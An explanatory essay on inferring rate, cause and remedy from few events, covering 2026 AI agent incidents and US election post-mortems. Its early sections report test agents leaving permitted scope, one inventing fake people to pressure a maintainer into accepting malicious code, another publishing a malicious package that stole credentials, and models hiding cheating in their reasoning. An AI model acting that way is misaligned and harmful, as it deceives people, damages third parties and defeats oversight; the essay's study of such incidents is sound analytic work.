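# Drawing reliable lessons from a small number of AI incidents

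## What a lesson from an AI incident claims

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm in the real world or does something there that its operators did not permit. Serious incidents are still rare. A handful from 2025 and 2026, including the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's test agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, now strongly influence what researchers, companies and governments believe about the risk from AI. People quickly offered explanations for each incident, and most explanations included a lesson. It is harder to tell whether the lessons are sound, because many different explanations can fit a small number of events.

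Definitions of "incident" differ in how close to harm an event must come, as Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Predictable Paths*. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the OECD, require actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. They classify events that could plausibly have led to such harm, including near misses, as "hazards."

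The wider meaning of "incident" is more useful to someone studying causes. *Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a security test in July 2026 in which an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several fake people to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Under the OECD's wording, that is probably a hazard. But the refusal is evidence about the maintainer, and the agent's actions up to that point would have been the same if the maintainer had approved the code.

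A deployment surprise is behaviour in a released AI product that the developer did not expect and testing did not reveal. Many are harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the company launched GPT-5.1. No test had revealed the increase, and the company found it after users complained that the model had become oddly overfamiliar.

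A high-variance event is one whose outcome could easily have differed under nearly identical starting conditions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which the company's model Mythos 5 uploaded a package containing hidden malicious code to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's own defences removed the package after roughly an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One was a scanner at a security company that the model had not known existed, and the code stole that company's credentials. If PyPI had removed the package sooner, the same act by the same model might have done little harm.

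### Agents and the records they leave

Most of the evidence on serious incidents concerns AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an agent as an AI that makes plans to reach goals, carries out multi-step tasks, and acts on its surroundings (creating files, using the web, delegating to other agents) with little or no human oversight. An agent consists of a model and the software around it, called a harness or scaffold, which gives the model its inputs and carries out its tool calls. Either part can be at fault. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a programming agent that fails to fix a bug because the scaffold never passed all the error messages to the model.

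A simple chatbot's failure may involve only one question and one answer. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an agent's incident unfolds over a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory accesses. Someone explaining an agent's failure can therefore attribute it to many more possible causes.

The transcript is the main record of an AI incident. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. The guide distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation.

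A transcript usually includes the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but this text alone cannot show whether the reasoning caused the action. Early in the PyPI run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if this were the real internet, then argued itself into the view that it was in a simulation. That argument may have led it to upload the package, or it may have uploaded the package anyway. There is also evidence that training can make the written reasoning less informative. Ezell and colleagues cite work by Baker and others in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide the behaviour. Ezell and colleagues still want investigators to have the chain of thought, which public incident databases usually lack.

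Several of the 2026 incidents began in a capture-the-flag test, a standard computer security exercise. The tester gives the model a fictional scenario in which a piece of secret information, the flag, is on another machine in the network. The model's task is to break into that machine and retrieve the flag by any method. The model is meant to attack, but only within the exercise, and these incidents involved machines outside it. In Anthropic's three incidents, the model was told in the prompt that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection live. In its own testing, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access.

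### Rate, cause and remedy

A "lesson" from an incident usually mixes three claims: how often such events happen (the rate), what produced this one (the cause), and what would prevent the next (the remedy). People switch between them without noticing, so they can seem to disagree when they are talking about different things.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* collected expert reactions to the AISI case and the ones before it. Three of the experts made different kinds of claim, and all three could be right. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute gave a cause: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, stressed that similar behaviour had appeared at several developers, which is closer to a claim about rate. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the common failure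 was a lack of monitoring. That points to a remedy, possibly a very good one, but it does not explain why an agent made up fake people.

Investigators have started to separate these claims. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the evaluation organisation METR wants investigators to establish the root cause and then assess separately whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address it. AISI listed contributing factors and lessons under separate headings, and said it could not yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

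In an invented example, a furniture shop runs an agent that handles complaints and may refund up to 50 euros at a time. One Saturday a customer asks for 4,000 euros back for a sofa, and the agent pays it in 80 refunds of 50 euros. On Monday the manager writes to the staff: "These agents dodge their limits constantly. It's the new model we installed on Thursday. We're going back to the old one."

"Constantly" is a claim about rate, and the sofa transcript gives almost no evidence about that. The manager needs to count all the requests above 50 euros and how many of them ended in a split refund. If the logs contain 5,000 such requests and this is the only split, the manager is badly wrong about the rate.

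Blaming the new model is a claim about cause, which the count does not help establish. To test it, the manager needs to run the same conversation many times with both the old model and the new one. Suppose both models split the refund in about 30 of 100 tries, but never do so when the customer's question "couldn't you just send it in parts?" is removed. Then the switch to the new model did not cause the split refund.

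The remedy needs its own test, under conditions where the failure would otherwise occur. Going back to the old model would fail that test. A cap on total refunds per order would pass, even if the manager who introduced it still blamed the new model. A correct diagnosis can also lead to a remedy that fails. A colleague who has correctly identified the customer's sentence as the cause might block any message containing "in parts", but the failure could recur when another customer asks for instalments.

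### Counting events: the base rate

The base rate is how often a kind of event happens per run, per year or per user. People tend to notice the number of events and overlook the number of runs, years or users it is divided by. Anthropic found its three incidents in six of 141,006 test runs, about one run in 23,500. AISI found out-of-scope actions in ten of 122 runs, about one in twelve, which is roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's rate.

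The two figures are consistent because they cover different behavior in different runs. Anthropic looked across its tests for runs in which a model broke into real systems. AISI counted any action beyond the permitted scope, in a single challenge with internet access deliberately open. The rate within AISI's data also depends on which runs are included. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions, both in one run. Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. None of these rates applies to ordinary use, because the testers had switched off safeguards that normally ship with the models.

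The number of attempts also affects what an incident shows. If an agent misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, a laboratory that runs it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. At 10,000 runs, it is close to certain. An incident that occurs among many runs is therefore weak evidence that the misbehaviour happens often.

### Asking what would have happened otherwise

A but-for cause is a factor without which the outcome would not have happened. The test is to remove the factor, in thought or in an actual rerun, and see whether the outcome still happens. In the furniture shop example, the customer's sentence passes this test, as do the missing cap on refunds per order and, strictly, the customer's decision to buy a sofa. Every event has many but-for causes, and a causal story (an account that names what produced an outcome, whether or not anyone has tested it) picks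 one or two of them. The choice often reflects what the person telling the story can change. Ezell and colleagues see this as an advantage. When malicious text on a web page tricks an agent into leaking a user's data, the developer can clean the inputs better and the operator can block the site, and both are addressing real causes.

The but-for test has two weaknesses. If either of two factors would have been enough alone, removing one changes nothing, so the test wrongly implies that neither was a cause. An agent's behaviour can also vary between runs, so but-for causes are mostly a matter of degree. For example, removing a factor may reduce the behaviour from 30 runs in 100 to 2.

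Many but-for claims about real incidents are guesses, some of them good. Anthropic thinks its models would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had specified which systems were in scope. That is plausible and fairly easy to test, but the company presented no test with the claim.

### Rules that fit the past too well

Overfitting means fitting an explanation to the incidental details of past cases, so that it fails on new ones. Here are five invented test runs and a sixth that has not finished.

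| Run | Internet | Solvable as intended | Length | Started | Left permitted scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | no | 9 hours | Saturday | yes |
| 2 | closed | yes | 2 hours | Tuesday | no |
| 3 | open | no | 7 hours | Sunday | yes |
| 4 | closed | yes | 3 hours | Thursday | no |
| 5 | open | no | 8 hours | Saturday | yes |
| 6 | open | yes | 9 hours | Wednesday | ? |

Four different rules each fit all five finished runs: agents leave their scope when the internet is open, when the task is impossible, when the run lasts more than five hours, or at weekends. For run 6, the internet and length rules predict trouble, while the other two predict none. Even careful study of the five past runs cannot show which rule is right. Most readers will rightly reject the weekend rule, but they do so using knowledge from outside the table.

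A perfect fit is also more likely to arise by chance than it looks. If a fact is unrelated to the outcome and has a 50% chance of holding for any given run, it will match all five results one time in 32. An analyst who checks 100 such facts should expect about three perfect matches.

Real cases have the same structure. The difficulty of the task may well have contributed to the AISI incident, because in a number of runs a faulty prompt implied that no legitimate solution existed. But difficulty cannot fully explain the incident, because in some runs, the equivalents of run 6, the agent had the instructions it needed and went out of bounds anyway. In Anthropic's three incidents, the oldest model kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, and the newest one stopped. Newer models may behave better, or the difference may be due to the scenario, since each model faced a different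 one. Anthropic itself warned that this was not a controlled comparison.

Remedies can also overfit, suiting the incident that prompted them but not the next one. Astral Codex Ten's *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* describes two scandals that hit effective altruism, a movement that uses calculation to decide how to do good. After Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto exchange FTX collapsed, people told the movement to call out a deceptive chief executive early, even without proof, and to insist on strong boards. After OpenAI's board tried and failed to dismiss its chief executive, they told the movement never to accuse a chief executive without proof, and to beware of overly strong boards.

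### Why elections are a useful comparison

Analysts have been explaining elections for far longer than AI incidents, and under similar conditions. National elections are rare, many people watch them closely, and the explanations start at once. Close elections also have the problem of too many but-for causes. Strength In Numbers' *Why so much election analysis is basically useless* argues that when the margin is small, almost any factor could have decided the race, so we can't use the result to rank the factors by importance.

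AI incidents are much easier to study in one respect, because an investigator can start an agent again from the same point in its transcript, change one line, and do this 100 times, whereas nobody can hold the 2024 election again with lower inflation. This only works if somebody kept the model, the environment and the logs. The EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period may end before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker has built up slowly.

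## How election results are explained and why the explanations fail

### Two parties review their defeats

In March 2013, four months after Mitt Romney lost the presidential election to Barack Obama, the Republican National Committee (RNC), which runs the party nationally, published a review of the defeat. For the RNC's *Growth & Opportunity Project* (2013), the organisers met or spoke to more than 2,600 people, and more than 36,000 answered an online survey. Much of the advice concerned data, fundraising and the primary calendar, but people remember the advice on Hispanic voters. George W. Bush had once won 44% of them, and Romney won only 27%. The review urged the party to "embrace and champion comprehensive immigration reform" and predicted that its appeal would otherwise shrink to its core supporters.

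Hispanic voters made up 10% of the 2012 electorate. If Romney had matched Bush's 44% of their vote, he would have gained 1.7 points nationally and Obama would have lost about as many, cutting Obama's 3.9-point margin by 3.4 points. The Hispanic vote was therefore not the whole reason Romney lost. This doesn't refute the review's argument, which was also based on the electorate becoming more diverse. The Washington Times (2013) quoted a critic who complained more broadly that, without specific reasons for the defeat, the advice was like a doctor telling a patient with vague symptoms to eat better, exercise and sleep.

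The party soon dropped the immigration advice. A year later, Memoli (2014) reported in the Los Angeles Times that the party's chairman was proud of the new data operation but distanced himself from immigration reform. In 2016 Donald Trump ran on the opposite of the advice and won. By 2024, according to Strength In Numbers, the Republican share of the Latino vote had reached 48%, up from 36% four years earlier.

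The review forecast that the party's appeal would shrink without reform. The party did not reform and its appeal grew, so the forecast was wrong. But this did not test the review's advice, because the party never followed it. A Republican who backed immigration reform in 2016 might have won by more, or might have lost the primary.

The Democratic National Committee (DNC) had more trouble with its review of 2024, when Kamala Harris lost to Trump. Its chair, Ken Martin, received the text from a consultant, Paul Rivera, in late 2025 and shelved it. After months of pressure, he released all 192 pages on May 21, 2026, and apologized for the delay. Martin said the review had arrived without source material, so fixing it would have meant starting again (Peoples, 2026, *Read the DNC's full post-election autopsy for the 2024 campaign*). The party added a disclaimer to every page and margin notes,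 many of which read "No evidence provided".

Rivera blamed the White House's failure to prepare Harris, a lack of attacks on Trump, and the campaign's neglect of men and rural voters. *4 takeaways from the DNC's long-awaited 2024 election autopsy report* (Peoples, 2026) lists some large gaps in the report, including Gaza and Joe Biden's decision to run again at 81. In August Rivera released another chapter, which the DNC says it never received. According to NOTUS's *Author of Democrats' 2024 Autopsy Releases 'Missing' Chapter* (2026), Rivera asks in that chapter whether 2024 had "a single point of failure" and answers that "perhaps" it was Biden's decision to run again.

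The DNC's *Build to Win. Build to Last* (2026) ends its account of nearly every race with a paragraph headed "The Lesson". In North Carolina, Josh Stein ran about 7 points ahead of Harris, winning the governorship while she lost the state. Rivera calls wins like this a blueprint: talk about living costs, court men, and compete in rural areas. But Stein's opponent was Mark Robinson, whose campaign collapsed after reports that he had called himself a "Black Nazi" on a porn site.

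Rivera had a good comparison in Jeff Jackson, the Democratic candidate for attorney general in the same state on the same day, who faced a conventional Republican and ran about 4 points ahead of Harris. So perhaps half of Stein's advantage came from Robinson's collapse, although Jackson also had less money and less press. Rivera discusses all of this, but his closing lessons still credit Stein's approach.

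The other races have similar problems. Bob Ferguson's win in Washington state appears as part of the blueprint and, a few pages later, as a warning, because he ran behind Harris. One page has Joyce Craig, who lost in New Hampshire, doing worse than Harris in every demographic group, and a later page has her doing 5 points better than Harris among men. With a handful of races and dozens of facts about each, a writer can find a lesson in any race.

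### A narrow defeat has too many causes

G. Elliott Morris, the analyst who writes Strength In Numbers, published two responses to the review, a week apart. In the first, Morris named inflation as the main cause of the defeat, and in the second, the Strength In Numbers article, argued that the causes of a close result can't be ranked. The two positions look contradictory.

According to the figures behind the second article, Trump won by 1.7 points in the state that took him past the required number of electoral votes. His leads in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin added up to about 230,000 votes, or 0.15% of the 152 million cast. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two, so about 115,000 people switching in the right places could have elected Harris. Morris points out that inflation, presidential popularity and several other factors typically have effects at least twice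 the size of Trump's winning margin. The result also supports opposite conclusions, because people who think the Democrats were too moderate can point to the loss of young voters, while people who think the party was too left-wing can point to the loss of workers.

Morris calls such elections "overdetermined", but in the strict sense, an overdetermined defeat would still have happened if any one of its causes had been removed. In a narrow defeat, almost every problem that lowered the party's margin is a but-for cause, meaning that the party would have won without it. Suppose a party would have won by 8.3 points, but five separate problems each lowered its margin by 2, and it lost by 1.7. If any one problem had been removed, it would have won by 0.3, so all five are but-for causes. Suppose instead that the party would have won by 5 points, but two problems each lowered its margin by 8, and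 it lost by 11. That defeat is overdetermined, because the party would still have lost by 3 if either problem had been removed, so neither is a but-for cause.

In a close election, nearly every factor changed the winner, so asking which ones did cannot separate the major factors from the minor ones. Their effects can still differ greatly in size. If Harris lost 4 points to inflation and a tenth of a point to rain, inflation was 40 times as important, whether the race was close or a landslide. Analysts have to estimate those sizes from evidence other than who won.

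Morris's two articles are mostly consistent, because his case for inflation rests on other elections and other countries, while his case against ranking causes applies to the 2024 result taken alone. But he goes too far when he suggests that a party might as well choose a cause to fix at random. Rivera errs in the other direction. He reports the tiny margins, yet calls it "denialist" to argue that a slightly different policy or candidate would have won. That argument is probably true, although it doesn't show that the party is in good health.

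Likewise, an investigator of an AI incident may show that changing one factor, such as making the prompt clearer in the PyPI case, would have prevented the harm. This does not show that that factor mattered most.

### Comparing 2024 with something

To estimate the size of an effect, an analyst needs cases to compare. Morris first compares 2024 with earlier elections. His model predicts the vote for the president's party from the president's net approval in June and average consumer sentiment over two years. He fitted it to the elections from 1956 to 2020, and for 2024 it predicted that Harris would get about 48% of the two-party vote, with an 80% chance of landing between 46.6% and 49.9%. She got 49.3%. By this comparison, she did slightly better than a Democrat should have expected, and her defeat needs no special explanation.

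The second comparison is with other countries. John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times found that every governing party that faced voters in a developed democracy in 2024 lost vote share. Britain's Conservatives lost heavily, and Japan's Liberal Democrats lost their majority. This is strong evidence against explanations that treat the Democrats' own mistakes as the main cause of Harris's defeat.

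It is weaker evidence for inflation in particular. Morris treats inflation as the one thing these countries had in common, but they had also all just come through a pandemic, and many had seen interest rates jump. Harris's fairly small loss also doesn't prove that she ran a better campaign than incumbents abroad, because the American economy was in better shape than most, the president himself was not on the ballot, and voters in a polarised country switch parties less often.

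The economic story also faces a serious objection. Dorf on Law's *The Left's Conventional Wisdom about Last Year's Election Results Is Still Wrong* (2025) points out that demographic groups moved by very different amounts between 2020 and 2024, and that nobody had explained why economic worry would do that. White voters gave Trump 55% both times, while his share of Hispanic voters rose by 12 points. The economic story could still be right, because rising prices probably hurt some groups more than others, but its supporters need to show that the groups hurt most moved furthest. The foreign comparison explains only the general direction of the shift.

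Some explanations are harder to check than they seem. Many Democrats blamed Harris's loss on the short campaign, which gave her only 107 days. Roll Call's *An autopsy of the DNC campaign autopsy* (2026) argues that she clearly had enough time, because she led the polling average on 83 of those days. But she still led that average by 0.1 points the day before the election, and she lost by 1.5. If the polls had overstated her margin by that much all along, she was actually behind on many of those 83 days.

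Other popular lessons from 2024 fail because they have no comparison behind them at all:

- *Harris ran a bad campaign.* All seven swing states moved towards Trump by less than the country as a whole, and those states are where the two campaigns fought hardest. That suggests her campaign was the more effective one, although swing states differ from the rest in other ways too.
- *Elon Musk's turnout operation worked, and Harris's celebrity concerts were a waste.* If a few more people in three states had voted for her, commentators would probably have praised the concerts. The result says almost nothing about either.
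- *Money doesn't matter, because Harris raised more and lost.* To know that, one would have to know how much she would have lost by with less money.
- *Trump is an unusually strong candidate.* He beat a very unpopular opponent in 2016, and in 2024 he ran against the governing party in the worst year for governing parties in decades.
- *The American people turned out to be different from what we thought.* The result differed from the final polls by about 2.5 points on the margin, which is about one voter in 80 choosing the other side.

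### One polling lesson, followed forward

Learning from elections is easier in polling than in campaign strategy, because pollsters publish numbers, find out within days how wrong they were, and lose business if they keep getting it wrong.

In 2016 the polls underestimated Trump, especially in the Midwest. A task force from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, found some well-supported reasons. Voters who decided late favored Trump in key states. Graduates were also more likely to answer polls and to support Hillary Clinton, and many state polls had not adjusted for the excess of graduates in their samples. This had done little harm in earlier elections, when education was a poorer guide to how people voted. The obvious remedy was to weight by education, so that graduates count for no more than their share of the population.

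Most pollsters did so, and in 2020 the error was larger. A second task force found that national polls from the last two weeks had overstated Biden's margin by 3.9 points on average, and state polls by 4.3. It judged the national error the worst in 40 years. The task force ruled out education weighting, late deciders and Trump supporters who lied about their choice, but could not establish what had caused the error. It suspected that the Trump supporters who answered polls differed from those who did not, but could not confirm this without data from the people who had not responded.

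The 2016 diagnosis may well have been correct. Education weighting fixed a real fault, and the next error came from a different fault or from an existing one that had grown worse. In 2024 the polls missed in the same direction again, by about 2.5 points, which is ordinary by historical standards.

At least four explanations fit the three misses:

1. Each year had its own accident. Three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time, so the run needs no common cause.
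2. The polls had a real fault that pollsters were slow to correct, and their reputations will force them to correct it by 2028.
3. The fault is specific to Trump, some of whose supporters vote only for him and are very hard to reach.
4. People who vote only in presidential elections now lean Republican, and pollsters miss them.

The first three explanations predict no particular polling bias in 2028, when Trump will not be running. Only the fourth predicts another miss in the same direction. Midterm elections can't distinguish the third from the fourth, because Trump is not on the ballot and the occasional voters stay at home. The 2018 and 2022 polls showed no such bias, as both explanations would predict. There may be no better evidence until the single election in 2028.

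A good record can also mislead. Ann Selzer's Iowa polls were famous for their accuracy, including in 2016 and 2020, and she adjusted her samples for little more than age and sex. Admirers credited her success to making so few adjustments. Her last poll of 2024 put Harris 3 points ahead in Iowa, and Trump won the state by 13. The most likely explanation is that more Democrats than Republicans answered, which adjusting for party registration or past vote would have corrected. She had probably been lucky that this problem didn't distort her earlier polls.

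### Seventeen data points

There were 17 US presidential elections from 1956 to 2020. Someone who wants to predict the vote can choose from hundreds of data series, such as growth, income, unemployment, petrol prices, approval and terms in office, each measured over any period they like. With only 17 results to match, about one in 100 series unrelated to elections will still have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the vote, positive or negative, which is enough to "explain" more than a third of the variation.

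The usual defence is to stick to a few variables that make sense, and good forecasters do. Even then, the model tends to change after each surprise. Alan Abramowitz's "Time for Change" model, one of the best known, began with the president's approval, second-quarter economic growth, and whether the president's party had been in office for more than one term. Several elections then came out closer than the formula implied, so for 2012 Abramowitz added a variable for political polarisation. In 2016 the model predicted that Trump would narrowly win the popular vote, which Clinton won by 2 points. In 2020 the pandemic pushed growth figures far outside the historical range, and Abramowitz switched to a simplified version based on approval.

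Each change had a good reason, but a modeller can nearly always find a good reason to change a model after it misses. Each change makes the model fit past elections better, but it also means that the next forecast comes from an untested formula. It would take decades of further elections to tell a skilled forecaster from a lucky one.

Morris's model is less exposed to this because it has two variables and he kept the 2024 election out of the fitting. But he published it in 2026, when he already knew the 2024 result and could have dropped a version that failed. Political scientists had used similar variables for decades, which is reassuring. The width of the forecast is a bigger limit. A range of 3.3 points in vote share is 6.6 points in the margin. The model can show that a Democratic defeat was unsurprising, but it can't detect a campaign mistake worth 2 points, which would have been enough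 to decide the election.

### Why the stories come so easily

Some of the reasons are commercial. Morris observes that consultants can sell a party better advertising but can't sell it anything to fix inflation. Donor groups and think tanks promoted Rivera's review because it seemed to support what they already believed. But psychologists have studied how people explain too much even when they have nothing to sell.

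In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He listed four possible outcomes and asked how likely each had been, given the facts in the text. Students who did not know how the war had ended gave a British victory 34% on average and a Gurkha victory 21%. Students who read the same text with a final sentence saying that the British had won gave a British victory 57%, and those who read that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory 38%. The students also judged different facts to be relevant depending on the ending they had read. In a further experiment Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have done without knowing the outcome, and most of the effect remained.

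This is hindsight bias, which also distorts memory. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to give odds on possible results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall those odds. When the students believed something had happened, they tended to remember giving it higher odds than they had.

Outcome bias is a different mistake, in which people let the result of a decision affect their judgment of whether it was a good one. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey reported five experiments on it in 1988. In one case, a doctor decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add about five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. Students read some descriptions in which the operation succeeded and others in which the patient died. They knew everything the doctor had known,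 but still rated the decision as better when the patient lived. When asked, most said that the outcome should not affect their rating.

In 2024 a French trader bet tens of millions of dollars that Trump would win the election, and he won the bet. He had paid for private polls that asked people whom their neighbours would vote for, and many observers concluded that he had found something the pollsters had missed. But the method is flawed because it can record which party leads in each area without recording by how much. If a third of a state's people live in a city that votes 80% Democratic, and the rest live in areas that vote 35% Democratic, the state is evenly split. Yet if everyone correctly names the party most of their neighbours support, two-thirds will say Republican. A 2022 poll for NPR included a similar question about friends and family. The answers showed a Republican lead of 16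 points, while the ordinary question in the same poll showed a lead of 3, which was about right. The trader most likely made a poor argument and got lucky.

Outcome bias can also make the AISI incident look milder than it was, because the maintainer happened to refuse the code.

Mukharji and Zeckhauser (2019), in *Bound to Happen*, add a third bias, which they call explanation bias. It makes people too sure of one account of why an event happened, even if the event surprised them. Hindsight bias, by contrast, makes people too sure that they saw the event coming. Mukharji and Zeckhauser counted articles in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal in the 30 days before and after the 2016 election. Articles mentioning working-class men, a group thought to favour Trump, rose from 97 to 182, while those mentioning suburban women, thought to favour Clinton, fell from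 87 to 50. Broader explanations grew faster still. Articles mentioning "populism" or "populist" rose from 259 to 595, and those mentioning "globalization" from 82 to 217. The voters and the forces behind them were the same in both months, but after the election reporters knew who had won, by a very thin margin in a few states.

The count is suggestive but crude, because the search picked up any article containing the words, whether or not it used them to explain anything. Some of the shift is also legitimate, since exit polls and county results gave reporters information about who had voted for whom. Mukharji and Zeckhauser accept this, but doubt that it can justify such a large shift after such a narrow result. Their doubt seems right, because if Clinton had won by 1 point, the same working-class men would have voted in nearly the same way, and far fewer people would have written about them.

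One of their remedies is to put people back in the position of not knowing the outcome. In a Harvard teaching exercise, students play British bankers who hold options on American railroad shares that expire on April 12, 1861, the day the Civil War began. They read the newspapers of the time and decide whether to buy the shares. Although the students know there was a war, they find out how hard it was to see it coming from the papers.

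### Explanations with better support

Elections can still be explained. Millions of people vote in each one, in thousands of places, so an analyst who breaks the result down has much more evidence than one who looks only at the overall result.

The journalist Dan Rosenheck found that the foreign-born share of a county's population accounted for about half of the variation in how far counties moved towards Trump in 2024. The accidents of one campaign are unlikely to have produced such a strong pattern across so many counties. But the pattern does not show whether the immigrants in those counties moved towards Trump or their neighbours did.

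Researchers need to follow individuals to find that out. Pew Research Center's *Behind Trump's 2024 Victory, a More Racially and Ethnically Diverse Voter Coalition* surveyed the same people after successive elections and looked them up in voter files, the official records of who has voted. The files don't show whom anyone voted for, but Pew could use them to identify respondents who claimed to have voted and hadn't. It matched 94% of the people it looked for. Naturalised citizens backed Biden by 59% to 38% in 2020, but Harris by only 51% to 47% in 2024. So the county pattern at least partly reflected how immigrants themselves voted.

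The obvious explanation, that many immigrants and Latinos changed their minds about Trump, is mostly wrong. Pew Research Center's *Voting patterns in the 2024 election* (2025) shows that among naturalised citizens, switches from Biden to Trump and switches the other way cancelled out. The shift came from changes in who voted. Of the naturalised citizens who voted in 2020 but not in 2024, 67% had supported Biden. Of those who voted in 2024 but not in 2020, 57% chose Trump. The Hispanic vote shifted mainly for the same reason. A party that wants those votes back would plan differently depending on whether its supporters had switched sides or stayed at home, and it could not have learned which from the national result or the county map.

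Researchers have used voter files to settle other disputes too. Before the election, good polls disagreed about whether young men were moving towards Trump. The Liberal Patriot's *A Final, Comprehensive Look at How Trump Won in 2024* reports that later studies of verified voters confirmed the shift. Pew found that men under 50 backed Biden by 10 points in 2020 and Trump by 1 point in 2024. Such studies are good at showing who moved but less useful for explaining why.

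Randomised experiments can answer some of the "why" questions. Before a Michigan primary in 2006, Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer sent letters to randomly chosen households. One version showed which of the recipient's neighbours had voted in past elections and promised an updated list afterwards. Turnout was 37.8% among people who got that letter and 29.7% among people who got none. Because the letters were assigned at random, that letter almost certainly caused the difference. Changing whom people vote for is harder. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of about zero on vote choice in general elections.

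Those results should make anyone cautious about a review that blames a defeat on too few attack ads. An experiment on letters can't show what would have happened if Biden had stepped aside in 2023. But a party that ran such tests throughout a campaign would learn more than from a review written afterwards, and Strength In Numbers recommends that parties do roughly that.

### How people explained the 2026 midterms

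The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *How Democrats broke into Republican America* (2026), three weeks later they had taken nine Senate seats from Republicans, the most since 1958, and 46 House seats, with four races still open.

By the next morning, NPR's *6 takeaways from Democrats' big wave on election night* (2026) had put Trump first among its explanations, saying the election was about him, as he had wanted. McCormick, Rodriguez and Thomas (2026), in *How Democrats Coalesced Around the Economy to Pull Off a Stunning Victory*, also published by then, credited a united message about the cost of living, good candidates and a refusal to fight over culture, though they called the result more a rejection of Trump than a mandate for the Democrats. Two days later, the DNC's *IN THE STATES* (2026) announced that working people had put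 their trust in the party's agenda. Morris had warned in May that Democrats might mistake a win like this for an endorsement.

Morris's economic explanation of the 2024 result did fairly well in 2026. If voters punish whoever is in charge when prices are high, they should punish Republicans as readily as Democrats, and in May Morris predicted a "substantial Republican defeat" on those grounds. The prediction came true, but this is modest evidence for his explanation. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, so most theories implied the same outcome. A Pew survey in October also put Trump's approval at 30%, and the result doesn't show whether people disapproved of him because of prices or for other reasons. A week after his May forecast, Morris also wrote that the 2026 election would probably be close because recent elections had been. That pattern came from only a handful of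 elections, and it didn't hold in 2026.

Rivera had argued that opposition to Trump "has limits" and that Democrats must give people something to vote for. The 2026 election provided little support for this argument. In the October survey, 44% of voters described their vote for Congress as a vote against Trump, and only 19% as a vote for him. Opposition to Trump seems to have helped Democrats a great deal. It may not do so in a presidential election with a different Republican on the ballot, so Rivera could still be right.

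The midterms did not settle the fight between the Democratic Party's left and its centre. In *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, Mesa (2026) notes that at least five candidates backed by the Democratic Socialists of America won, that moderates took Senate seats in Texas and North Carolina, and that each side would claim the victory. The effect of the party's cost-of-living message is also hard to judge, because Democrats of every kind ran on it and there is no comparable group of Democrats who didn't. The message looks like a good idea, since 89% of voters in the Voter Poll, a large survey for news organisations, called living costs a crucial or major factor in their choice. But to measure its effect, the party would have had to send a different message to a random selection of voters.

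## How far one event should change an estimate of risk

When something happens once, it becomes more believable that it happens often. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, shows how much more. To use it, people have to say what they believed before the event, which is usually the hard part.

### Two theories about laboratory leaks

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay "Against Learning From Dramatic Events" gives an example. Suppose that before COVID someone found two theories equally plausible. On one theory, the chance of a pandemic that begins with a laboratory leak is 33% per decade, and on the other it is 10%. Their forecast for the next decade is the average, 21.5%.

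Then a decade passes in which a leak does cause a pandemic. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on each theory by the probability that the theory gave to what happened:

- 33% theory: 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.165
- 10% theory: 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.050

The total is 0.215. Dividing each figure by the total gives the new weights, 76.7% and 23.3%. The new forecast is 0.767 × 33% + 0.233 × 10%, or 27.7%. (Alexander rounded along the way and got 27.5%.)

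If the decade passes without a leak, we repeat the steps with the chances of no leak, 67% and 90%. The products are 0.335 and 0.450, which give new weights of 42.7% and 57.3% and lower the forecast to 19.8%.

Alexander concludes that it hardly matters for policy whether COVID came from a laboratory. Anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at a risk of 27.5% per decade should probably want to ban it at 20% too.

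The change is small because the two theories' estimates are close together. Even if the leak had proved the 33% theory, the forecast could not have risen above 33%. If the lower theory's estimate were 1% instead of 10%, the forecast would start at 17%. After one leak, the 33% theory would have 97% of the weight and the forecast would be about 32%, nearly double.

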